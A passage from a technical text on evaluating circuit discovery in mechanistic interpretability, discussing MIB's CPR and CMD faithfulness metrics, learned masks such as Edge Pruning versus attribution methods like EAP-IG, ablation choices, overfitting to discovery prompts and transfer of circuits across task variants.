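both taken from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and perfect agreement, so 0 is best, and a circuit that exceeds the model's logit difference does as much damage as one that falls short by the same amount.

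MIB evaluates nine circuits, which keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges, plus the intact model at 100%. It plots faithfulness against size, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the trapezoids under them. The total is a weighted sum of the faithfulness scores, in which each circuit's weight is half the distance between the sizes on either side of it.

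Circuits can consist of edges, whole components or parts of components, so the benchmark also needs a common measure of size. A component's output is a vector, and Mueller and colleagues call each number in it a neuron. Their weighted edge count multiplies each edge in the circuit by the fraction of the sending component's neurons that the circuit keeps, then adds up the results. For example, if a component has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps 192 of its 768 neurons, those edges count as 25.

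Keeping a whole component means keeping all its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 of them, or 1.3% of the total, which is more than Edge Pruning's entire circuit contains at 98.8% sparsity. Methods that select components or neurons score worse on MIB than methods that select edges, and Mueller and colleagues give these extra edges as the likely reason.

The following table shows how the sums work for two invented curves.

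| Share kept | Edges in GPT-2 small | Weight | f, curve A | f, curve B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 64 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1% | 324 | 0.0075 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 649 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 1,624 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 50% | 16,245 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1 |
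| 100% | 32,491 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sum of the f values gives a CPR of 0.962 for curve A and 0.972 for curve B. The CMDs are 0.037 and 0.027, respectively. Curve B scores better on both measures, although its method finds no useful circuit with 162 edges, while curve A's method finds one of that size with a faithfulness of 0.85.

### Most of the area belongs to very large circuits

Curve B scores higher because most of the area comes from large circuits. About 90% of it lies above 10% of the edges, and less than 1% lies below 1%. The circuits at 20% and 50% have a combined weight of 0.6, although few people would try to read a circuit of 6,498 edges. The intact model, which scores 1 for every method, has another 0.25.

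Learned masks usually operate at the small end of the size range. Edge Pruning's circuits for CodeLlama-13B keep 1,041 and 1,464 edges, less than 0.04% of the total and below the smallest size on MIB's grid. Even its advantage over ACDC on IOI would barely affect CMD. If one curve jumped from 0 to 1 at 1.2% of edges and another at 3.2%, their CMDs on MIB's grid would be 0.014 and 0.034, a difference of only 0.02, even though the first circuit is well under half the size of the second.

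Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that this weighting counts the step from 1% to 2% of components as much as the step from 50% to 51%, where nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour. On a subject–verb agreement task in the model Qwen3-1.7B, they show two curves for which both CPR and CMD favour the one that rises late and then overshoots. They propose a circuit recognition score based on the area under the curve with circuit size on a logarithmic axis, where the ranges from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 100% each take up a third of the width. On this axis, curve A's average height is 0.88 and curve B's is 0.56, which reverses their order.

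Whether a logarithmic axis is a good choice also depends on what the circuit is for, though. Someone who wants to read the circuit would prefer curve A, even though it needs more than half the model's edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.96. Curve B reaches 1 with a tenth of the edges, so someone who needs a nearly exact match would prefer it.

The same conflict occurs with real curves. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in two versions of a model, an ordinary one and one trained adversarially, on inputs designed to mislead it. The ordinary version had the larger area under its curve, 0.87 against 0.60. Both reached 85% faithfulness at the same number of edges, but the ordinary version's curve then flattened, and it needed a much larger circuit to get close to full faithfulness. Such a crossing can't be seen from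 the area alone, so it helps to report the curve itself, or at least the size needed to reach several levels of faithfulness.

### Learned masks on the benchmark

UGS is the only learned mask among MIB's original baselines. Mueller and colleagues could run it on only three of their eleven combinations of model and task, which the table shows, because larger models exceeded the memory of an 80 GB GPU even with one prompt at a time. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and Qwen is Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The EAP-IG row uses the version that averages slopes at points between the two prompts' input encodings.

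| Method | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen MCQA | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

A method whose circuits all had f = 0 would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last trapezoid rises from f = 0 at 50% of edges to f = 1 at the intact model. The random baseline scores for GPT-2 match these values, so even a random half of its edges apparently recovers almost none of the IOI behaviour.

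On CMD, UGS ties with EAP-IG on one IOI column and is 0.01 behind on the other. CMD values this small are little help in judging small circuits. A method whose circuits scored 0 at every size up to 1%, and 1 from 2% upward, would have a CMD of 0.014, which rounds to 0.01. The table therefore doesn't show whether UGS finds better circuits than EAP-IG at 99% sparsity.

UGS scores much worse on MCQA, with a CMD of 0.20, but almost all of that distance comes from circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the model does. Area between the faithfulness curve and 1 always raises CMD, but it raises CPR only where the curve is above 1 and lowers it where the curve is below. If both scores describe the same circuits, the area above 1 is therefore (CPR + CMD − 1)/2. They do for UGS, because its θ values are all positive, so ranking them by value or by magnitude gives the same order. On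 MCQA the area above 1 is 0.185, which leaves only 0.015 below. On GPT-2 IOI the area above 1 is about 0, as one would hope for a method that trains its mask to match the model.

The benchmark's first competition produced modest changes in CMD and larger ones in CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. Entrants could submit one ranking or a separate circuit for each of the nine sizes, so a mask method could be trained for every size. A hybrid entry achieved the highest CPRs in the three columns above (2.43, 1.88 and 1.19), with CMDs of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04. It averaged three attribution methods with an Edge Pruning mask initialised from EAP-IG scores. Its CMD was clearly better than that of the EAP-IG version in the table only on MCQA, where another version of EAP-IG had already reached 0.05.

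Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, submitted the strongest CMD entry overall. They kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are selected. They removed edges whose scores changed sign when they resampled the training prompts, then used integer linear programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score. The optimization raised the total score well above greedy selection's but barely improved faithfulness. They conclude that the scores are probably inaccurate measures of an edge's importance, which would limit any method that uses them to select circuits.

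Some of the reported gains are also uncertain because the competition's tables compare scores on MIB's private test split with the EAP-IG scores that Mueller and colleagues published for the public split. On IOI, Nikankin and colleagues' CPRs were 1.89 for GPT-2, 1.71 for Qwen and 3.01 for Gemma-2. EAP-IG's scores on the private split were 1.89, 1.73 and 3.03, so the apparent improvements on GPT-2 and Qwen disappear. Nikankin and colleagues did improve on EAP-IG for Llama-3.1, scoring 2.39 against 2.04.

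### When a circuit outperforms the model

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits, averaged over all sizes, have a larger logit difference than the model they should explain. EAP-IG's CPR on IOI in Gemma-2 is 3.20. The intact model contributes 0.25 of that, so f must average nearly 4 across the nine circuits. If the model's logit difference were 3 and the empty circuit's were 0, a circuit with f = 4 would have a difference of 12. The odds on the right name would be about 160,000 to 1, compared with about 20 to 1 in the intact model.

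The cause is how MIB selects edges for CPR. Mueller and colleagues take the edges with the highest scores first and leave the negative ones until last. The resulting circuits can therefore beat the full model by leaving out components that lower its performance, as Li and Janson warned. For IOI, Wang and colleagues found such components in GPT-2 small, the "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

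Mueller and colleagues defend CPR as a measure for a different purpose, finding the components that help a model do a task. CPR serves that purpose and tests whether a method can distinguish helpful edges from harmful ones. But when a model contains parts that oppose each other, a circuit with only the helpful parts scores higher on CPR than one with both, even though it doesn't explain what the model computes. On GPT-2 IOI, UGS scores 0.97, which is close to ideal for a circuit meant to match the model, but it ranks far below EAP-IG, which scores 1.85.

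CPR is also sensitive to implementation details. On the same public test split of Gemma-2 IOI, Nikankin and colleagues' own EAP-IG baseline, with greedy selection, scored 5.62, while Mueller and colleagues report 3.20. That gap is larger than most gaps between methods.

### Does CMD punish correct attributions?

For CMD, Mueller and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, because a full account of the model should include harmful components too. EAP-IG's CPR of 3.20 and its CMD of 0.04 on Gemma-2 IOI were therefore measured on two different sets of circuits.

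Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that this penalises a method for correctly giving a harmful component a large negative score, because that component then enters the circuit early, lowers f and raises CMD. Their method modifies the backward pass to account for components that compensate for one another. It averaged a CPR of 2.13 across the benchmark, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but the two methods scored about the same on CMD.

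Suppose a model's logit difference is 0 for the empty circuit, and that helpful edges raise it by 6 while harmful edges lower it by 3, giving 3 for the full model. The helpful edges alone then have faithfulness f = 2, the harmful edges alone have f = −1, and both together have f = 1. A method that ranks a few harmful edges first will score poorly at small circuit sizes, even if all its attributions are accurate.

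The objection is sound when applied to ranking edges by absolute value, but CMD doesn't require that ranking. It only measures the distance between the circuits' outputs and the model's. Nikankin and colleagues also noticed that negative edges were over-selected, so they filled a fixed share of each circuit with positive edges first. Combined with their linear program, this lowered CMD on the public test set from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 IOI but raised it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 for Gemma-2 IOI. So the sign problem doesn't explain much of the remaining distance, at least for EAP-IG's scores.

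A learned mask largely avoids the problem because training evaluates whole combinations of edges. In the example above, the mask can keep a harmful edge when the circuit also contains the helpful edges it offsets. This is a good reason to prefer CMD for judging such masks, provided one also checks the small circuit sizes, which CMD gives little weight.

### The curve depends on the ablation

Circuit papers once differed in so many details that their faithfulness figures weren't comparable. Miller and colleagues showed this in 2024 by retesting published circuits. Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they ablated whole heads outside the circuit and left all connections between the remaining heads in place. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge that the circuit didn't specify, the figure rose to nearly 150%,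 and on some prompts it exceeded 10,000%. The number of prompts used to compute the average replacement signals also changed the result.

A circuit for completing documentation in Python code had a similar problem. It originally gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Keeping each connection only at the word positions named in the circuit's description sharply reduced the circuit's score.

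MIB removes much of this variation by giving every prompt a fixed twin and scoring all methods with the same ablation, logit-difference ratio and definition of size. This makes the scores comparable, but it also favours methods that search for circuits using the benchmark's own ablation. On GPT-2 IOI, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used signals from the twin prompts and 0.29 when it used average signals. Mueller and colleagues expected this because searching with the twin prompts more closely resembles the test.

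Faithfulness scores still depend on the choice of ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored four IOI circuits for GPT-2 small under three ablations, replacing signals with their averages, with signals from a prompt with three different names, or with Li and Janson's trained constants.

| Circuit | Size | f, average | f, other prompt | f, trained constants |
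|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's circuits have the faithfulness furthest from 1 when ablated with average signals, but the closest to 1 when ablated with signals from another prompt. The comparison using another prompt's signals favours them somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits by their scores under that ablation. But each circuit's edges are the same in every column, so a claim that one method has the better curve holds only for the ablation used to produce it.

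The same method can therefore do well in one study and badly in another. EAP did very badly on GPT-2 IOI in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison, yet its CMD of 0.03 on MIB equals that of UGS. Bhaskar and colleagues measured KL divergence over the whole vocabulary for circuits with 3.4% of edges, and took replacement signals from a random prompt with the same template. MIB measured the difference between two logits, mostly for much larger circuits, and took replacement signals from a copy of the prompt with only one name changed.

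### What a better curve establishes

Each point on a curve is a circuit that anyone can run, so a better curve proves that a smaller circuit can be equally faithful. Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity reaches a certain KL divergence on IOI with 1.2% of the edges under one type of ablation, so ACDC's circuit, with 3.2%, was larger than that level of faithfulness requires.

The extra edges may still do something in the intact model. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by looking at the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small rarely chooses the wrong name on IOI prompts, and in one of their test sets it did so on 225 of 26,000. A circuit can fail to match the model on nearly all of these prompts, by giving the correct name, with little effect on its average score.

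When edges outside the circuit were given another prompt's signals, the Edge Pruning circuits agreed with the model on 93.7% of the prompts it answered correctly but reproduced only 17.6% of its errors. EAP-IG's circuit agreed on 97.8% and reproduced 51.4%. The Edge Pruning circuits therefore matched the model's choices less often in both groups, even though they scored much better on the usual criteria, with an f of 1.002 instead of 0.905 and about one twenty-fourth as many edges. EAP-IG's circuit has an advantage in this comparison because it is larger and leaves out less of the model.

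Some of the missed errors may be near-ties, where a small change in the logits can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. This narrowed several gaps on other tasks, but every IOI circuit in the table still showed a gap.

They then added omitted heads back to the hand-found circuit, each at specific word positions. With 63 such additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the intact model's errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Those heads evidently influence which name the intact model chooses, even though the circuit's faithfulness was already 0.956 without them.

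## Scoring masks on unseen prompts of the same kind

A circuit's score on the prompts used to find it doesn't measure whether it would work on other prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier studies had nonetheless scored circuits on the same examples used to find them. To avoid this, the team split each dataset into one part for training the mask, one for choosing settings and one for testing the result.

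| Task | Train | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, one template | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| IOI, 30 templates | 200 | 200 | 36,084 |
| Later year (Greater-Than) | 150 | 150 | 12,240 |
| Gendered pronouns | 150 | 150 | 378 |
| Boolean expressions, CodeLlama-13B | 3,840 | 767 | 3,070 |

The size of the test set determines how precisely we can measure a mask's error rate. By the limit for a mask fixed in advance, an error rate measured on 36,084 prompts is within 0.01 of the true rate. With 378 prompts the margin is 0.06, and with 50 it is 0.17.

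Some later studies have used such a split, but not all. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), which scores edges separately at each position in the prompt, uses 500 prompts for discovery and 500 for evaluation. It keeps only prompts that the model answers validly, so its test can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applies a modified Edge Pruning to a small transformer that continues interleaved time series. It reports that the circuits for two consecutive predictions share no edges, but leaves full train and test splits to further experiments.

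### What more discovery prompts change

Bhaskar and colleagues also varied the number of IOI prompts used to discover circuits, with every circuit at about 96.6% sparsity. The table gives the circuits' KL divergence from the intact model.

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |

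ACDC has no result for 100,000 prompts because it is too slow. It took 11.3 hours with 400 prompts, so at the same rate 100,000 would take about four months.

Edge Pruning ran for the same number of training steps each time. With 200 prompts, it used each one about 480 times. With 100,000, it used about 96,000 different prompts, nearly all of them only once, so it had little opportunity to fit the peculiarities of any one prompt. If we treat the 100,000-prompt mask as free of sample overfitting, using only 200 prompts raised the divergence by 0.05. When the intact model gives the next word a probability of 100%, that increase lowers the circuit's probability for the word from 82% to 78%.

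The other 0.20 remains even with plentiful data, so it must have another cause, such as the small number of edges or an optimiser that misses the best mask. The result also shows how pessimistic the earlier mask-counting bound is, since that bound guarantees nothing for a circuit of this size found with 200 prompts.

EAP's divergence was higher with more prompts, but this isn't overfitting. EAP averages an estimate of each edge's effect over the prompts, so more prompts make the average more precise. Its circuits are unfaithful because the estimates are poor, which more data can't correct. A bad score on held-out prompts therefore doesn't show that a method has overfitted.

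The gap between a circuit's discovery score and its test score also doesn't measure how much the test score would improve with more prompts. Suppose the 200-prompt mask had a divergence of 0.10 on its discovery set. The gap would then be 0.15, but collecting more prompts would improve the test score by only 0.05. The main text of the Edge Pruning paper doesn't give the two scores side by side, and neither do the benchmark results discussed below, which compare two test sets.

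Both the training and held-out scores should come from the rounded circuit. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that switching from random gates to fixed ones after training can itself worsen performance, so the training loss may differ from the test score even if the mask hasn't overfitted.

### A test set that entrants can't see

Mueller and colleagues divide MIB's data into four parts. Researchers find circuits on the training set, tune their methods on the validation set, and can check their progress on a public test set. The fourth part is a private test set, which researchers can use only by submitting circuits to the leaderboard. Someone who tries many versions of a method and keeps the one with the best public score has indirectly fitted the public test set, and testing on the private set can reveal this.

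For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test sets. The appendix to the MIB paper describes a stricter split, in which each of the four parts has its own templates, names, objects and places. If the data were split this way, the public test set would also use templates and names absent from the training set. A mask overfitted to particular names should then do badly on both test sets, so comparing its scores on them wouldn't reveal the overfitting.

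*Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned mask that was one of the team's entries to the benchmark's competition. They trained it for 1,000 steps using Edge Pruning with a warm start from EAP-IG scores, and it also formed part of the hybrid entry. The table gives public and private CPR for this entry and three other methods. The team's parallel ensemble averages the scores of three attribution methods and doesn't train a mask.

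| Method | GPT-2 IOI | Qwen IOI | Qwen multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, warm start | 2.22 / 2.37 | 1.62 / 1.71 | 0.99 / 1.16 |
| UGS | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 1.17 / 1.17 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 1.89 | 1.63 / 1.73 | 1.16 / 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.06 / 2.11 | 1.83 / 1.88 | 0.99 / 0.79 |

Neither learned mask scored lower on the private prompts. But when CPR is this far above 1, a higher value doesn't mean a closer match to the model. Mondorf and colleagues even chose their settings to make CPR high and CMD low. The Edge Pruning entry's CMD hardly changed. It was 0.03 on both GPT-2 sets, rose from 0.01 to 0.02 on Qwen IOI and fell from 0.09 to 0.07 on multiple choice.

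Mondorf and colleagues also warn that their public scores may be unreliable because they couldn't exactly reproduce the benchmark's baselines. So part of the difference between the two sets could come from how they computed the scores.

Sample overfitting is most likely on multiple choice, which has only 110 training prompts, compared with 10,000 for IOI. If the warm-started runs used the full training sets, each IOI prompt came up about twice for GPT-2 and once for Qwen, while each multiple-choice prompt came up about 91 times. A mask has little chance to memorise a prompt used only once or twice in training.

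This task also has the smallest test sets, with 50 prompts each. Between the same two sets, the Edge Pruning entry gained 0.17 and the parallel ensemble lost 0.20. Changes of this size in opposite directions suggest that the scores are noisy. Comparing scores on the 110 training prompts with scores on the 100 test prompts would be more informative.

The validation set is just as small, and Mondorf and colleagues used it to choose settings from a list that allows 17,496 combinations. By the counting bound, the combination that looks best on 50 prompts could have an error rate up to 0.36 higher on new ones, so its validation score can't replace a test score.

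### Large errors on single prompts

A circuit can score well on average across unseen prompts and still score terribly on a few of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied this with attribution methods in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They measure unfaithfulness on each prompt as |1 − f|, where the denominator of f is how far the model's output moves toward the right answer when the original prompt replaces its twin.

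Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, so a bad score can't come from fitting a circuit to other prompts. Circuits of about 826 edges had low unfaithfulness on most prompts from one template, but on one prompt it was about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, and some larger circuits scored as high as 80.

They argue that such extreme values are mostly harmless because they occur where the model's own movement is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies a small error. The absolute difference between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts where the model's movement was large. They also found that when the model responds weakly, its most important edges contribute much less than usual while minor edges contribute about as much as usual, so the edges left out of the circuit account for a larger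 share of the total.

How much these prompts affect the average unfaithfulness depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the model's logit difference moves by 3.0 on each of 99 prompts and by 0.05 on one more, while the circuit's moves by 2.7 on each of the 99 and by 1.05 on the last. Unfaithfulness is then 0.1 on each of the 99 prompts and 20 on the last. Averaging these values gives 0.30, about three times what it would be without the last prompt. Averaging the movements first and then dividing gives 0.097, which the last prompt barely changes.

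Small denominators don't explain every hidden failure. The Edge Pruning circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced only 17.6% of the model's IOI errors, and that figure comes from counting answers, so small denominators can't distort it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses a similar measure, hard faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit and the model rank the same token first and 0 otherwise. This measure also avoids small denominators, but it counts a near-tie as a complete failure if the top token differs. Reporting the agreement rate with the distribution of absolute differences would show how often a circuit gives a different answer and how far its output is from the model's.

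### Finding the circuit again with different prompts

Another test is to draw a new discovery set from the same source, repeat the search and compare the circuits. If a mask depends on accidental features of its prompts, a new sample should produce a different mask.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) include this test in CircuitKIT, a software library described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. They also compare how the two searches rank all the parts, a comparison that doesn't depend on a cutoff. They found average Jaccard indices between 0.80 and 0.92 using EAP-IG on six models and two tasks.

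Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because the circuits kept 70% of the models' heads and MLPs. Two random selections of that size would share 49% of all components and together cover 91%, giving a Jaccard index of 0.54. At an index of 0.80, the circuits share 62% of all components, which is 63% of the way from chance (49%) to a perfect match (70%). For circuits that keep 1% of edges, the index expected by chance is only 0.005, so 0.80 would be much stronger evidence of stability. Seth and colleagues also used only three samples per task, which gives at best a rough idea of the spread.

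Some of EAP-IG's instability also comes from how it scores edges. Using the same model throughout, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared EAP-IG with their variant, CEAP, which weights each slope by how much the edge's signal changes at that step. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the four sets as much as EAP-IG's or more, with similar faithfulness.

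Both experiments use attribution methods. For learned masks, the random starting point also matters, as Bhaskar and colleagues found in 12 runs per task. To separate its effect from that of the discovery set, a researcher could train from five starting points on each of five discovery sets. These 25 runs would take about 19 hours on one H100 GPU at the speed of Edge Pruning with 200 IOI prompts.

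If two circuits found on different sets of prompts share few edges, each should be scored on the other's prompts. A large drop in score would indicate that the circuit overfit the prompts it was found on. If both circuits keep their scores, the model probably contains several sets of edges that can produce the same output, and the search does not clearly favor any one of them.

High overlap doesn't prove that a circuit is correct either. In the toy model, every sample of ABBA prompts is compatible with the first-name route, so a search that favours small circuits would find this two-edge shortcut each time, and the Jaccard index would be 1.

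### Why a larger test set can't expose imitation

Suppose D is the source of the prompts, M is the intact model and C is a circuit with a fixed ablation. The average score on held-out prompts estimates

L(C) = E_{x∼D} [ KL( p_M(· | x) ‖ p_C(· | x) ) ],

the circuit's expected divergence from the model on a prompt x from D. A larger test set gives a better estimate of L(C), but L(C) depends only on outputs. If two circuits give the same output on every prompt that D can produce, they have the same score on every test set from D, whatever its size. One could be the model's mechanism and the other an imitation.

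In the toy model, the backup route is such an imitation even if D includes both name orders. Held-out prompts can therefore rule out sample overfitting, within the test's precision, but not an imitation that works on all of D.

D depends on how researchers split the data. Bhaskar and colleagues chose their IOI prompts at random from a dataset with 30 templates. If all templates are equally common, 200 training prompts include about seven from each, and the chance that any template is missing is about 3%. The 36,084 test prompts therefore contain new combinations of names, places and objects, but almost certainly no new sentence structures. A mask that relied on a separate shortcut for each template could still score well on them. Holding out whole templates, as the MIB appendix describes, would be a harder test.

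### Designing and reporting the test

A sound report would first give the same rounded circuit's scores on its discovery set and on a random held-out set, using the same ablation for both. The difference measures overfitting to the sample. It would then give separate scores for prompts with new vocabulary and prompts with new templates, because if a circuit fails when both change at once, readers can't tell which change caused it.

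The test prompts should include some that the model answers incorrectly. Otherwise, a circuit that always gives the right answer will look more faithful than it is.

Researchers should choose the sparsity, the penalty λ and the rounding threshold on validation prompts, then fix them before looking at the test set. If they use test scores to pick the best point on a faithfulness–size curve, the score at that point is a biased estimate. They can avoid this by reporting the whole curve, provided they don't use the test set to choose the settings for each point.

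Results should cover every seed and discovery set, including the runs that went badly. Picking the most faithful circuit isn't reliable, because it can select one with worse held-out behaviour, as Geng and colleagues found using 30 seeds per task.

Confidence intervals need to reflect how the prompts were made. Prompts from one template resemble each other, so 36,084 prompts from 30 templates carry less information about new templates than 36,084 independent prompts would. Suppose the average divergence varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1, and individual prompts within a template vary by 0.3. Treating all prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.0017. Treating the templates as a random sample gives

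√(0.1²/30 + 0.3²/36,084) ≈ 0.018,

which is 11 times as large. Adding more prompts from the same templates would barely reduce it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 templates.

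## Scoring masks on changed prompts

A test set built from the same templates as the discovery set shares its regularities, so it can't show whether a mask depends on them. To check, a researcher changes a feature that stayed constant in the discovery set and scores the same circuit again without retraining it. The feature might be the sentence template, the number of people mentioned, the position of the answer or the kind of name. For example, if every discovery prompt pairs a woman's name with a man's, the changed prompts could use two names of the same gender. This test comes up again in the case study of weight-sparse models. Changing one feature at a time makes a drop in the score easier to explain.

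### What to compare

To interpret the circuit's score on the changed prompts, the researcher needs the intact model's performance on those prompts and the score of a second circuit found on them with the same method, size and ablation.

| Intact model | Old circuit | Circuit found on changed prompts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Gives wrong answers | – | The circuit may be copying the model's own failure |
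| Succeeds | Faithful | Faithful | The old circuit covers both kinds of prompt |
| Succeeds | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | The method, size or ablation may not suit the changed prompts |
| Succeeds | Unfaithful | Faithful | The old mask overfitted, or the model uses another mechanism here |

The result in the first row is common, because models can fail after changes that would hardly trouble a person. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. They identified the neurons behind each format using attribution scores computed from the model's own answers. Scores based on the correct answer would have pointed to neurons that could produce it, even in a model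 that rarely does. The more a model's English neurons overlapped with its digit neurons, the more accurate it tended to be in English, with a correlation of 0.75 across the models.

### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues ran the full comparison on 32 variants of four tasks. Seven are versions of IOI, five are addition problems, and three involve continuing a repeated list of names. The other 17 test entity binding, where the prompt lists what is in each box ("The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C") and the model has to name the contents of one of them. The variants differ in complexity (two people or three), syntax (ABBA or BABA order, or which item the question is about) or domain (real names or labels such as "Person X"). They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and skipped any task that a model couldn't do reliably.

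For each variant, they scored edges with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% as the circuit and tested it on 200 other prompts. These circuits come from attribution scores, not learned masks. EAP-IG averages each edge's score over the prompts and never optimises the whole circuit's output, so it has less opportunity to overfit than gradient descent on a mask.

If C_i is the circuit found on variant i and D_j is the test set of variant j, the shortfall in moving from i to j is

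Δ = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

Both scores use the same test prompts, so a harder variant doesn't automatically produce a shortfall. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only if Δ exceeded a noise floor. To estimate a variant's floor, they resampled its 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, and recorded how much its circuit's faithfulness differed between the two samples. The floor is the 95th percentile of 2,000 such differences. For each pair of variants, they used the larger of the two floors. The median floor was 0.056. They excluded one pair with a floor of about 1.22 because the intact model and the empty circuit had nearly the same logit difference on one of the two variants.

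That left 136 pairs, counting each model separately:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Rai and colleagues treat the seven failures in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap. Replacing names with letters in IOI caused three of the seven two-way failures, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

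The largest drop that Rai and colleagues highlight occurred in Qwen when the question moved from the first of eight boxes to the last. The first-box circuit scored 0.80 on first-box questions, according to their full results, and 0.27 on last-box questions, a drop of 0.53. The circuit found on last-box questions scored 0.93 on those questions, 0.66 higher than the first-box circuit. Rai and colleagues report that the first-box circuit fell from 0.93 to 0.27, but the 0.93 is the last-box circuit's score.

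### How much the transfer counts show

The last-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions. This counts as a successful transfer because the test penalises only shortfalls, although 1.22 is slightly further from the model's score than the first-box circuit's 0.80. Another Qwen circuit, found on lists of eight boxes, scored 1.98 on lists of two and also passed. In these counts, a circuit transfers if it favours the right answer at least about as strongly as the dedicated circuit does, even if it doesn't match the model.

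A transfer can also fail because one circuit is better than the other everywhere. In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit scored 0.59 on ABBA prompts and 0.52 on BABA prompts, so its score fell by only 0.07 when the names were reversed. The transfer still failed, because the BABA circuit scored 0.85 on BABA prompts. Reporting both a circuit's drop from its own prompts and its shortfall against the dedicated circuit would distinguish such cases from the entity-binding example, where both were large.

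The noise floor accounts for variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of discovery prompts. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's discovery prompts in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. Across pairs of different variants, the median index was 0.54 when the circuits transferred both ways, 0.55 when they transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs where they transferred neither way. By this measure, most circuits found on different variants overlap almost as much as two circuits found on the same variant. Repeating the search on new discovery prompts and measuring how much faithfulness changes would give a stricter floor.

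### One circuit for two tasks

If a circuit fails on changed prompts, an obvious remedy is to add such prompts to the discovery set. Rai and colleagues tried an extreme version, mixing two different tasks in equal parts. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits in Llama that each keep 5% of the edges.

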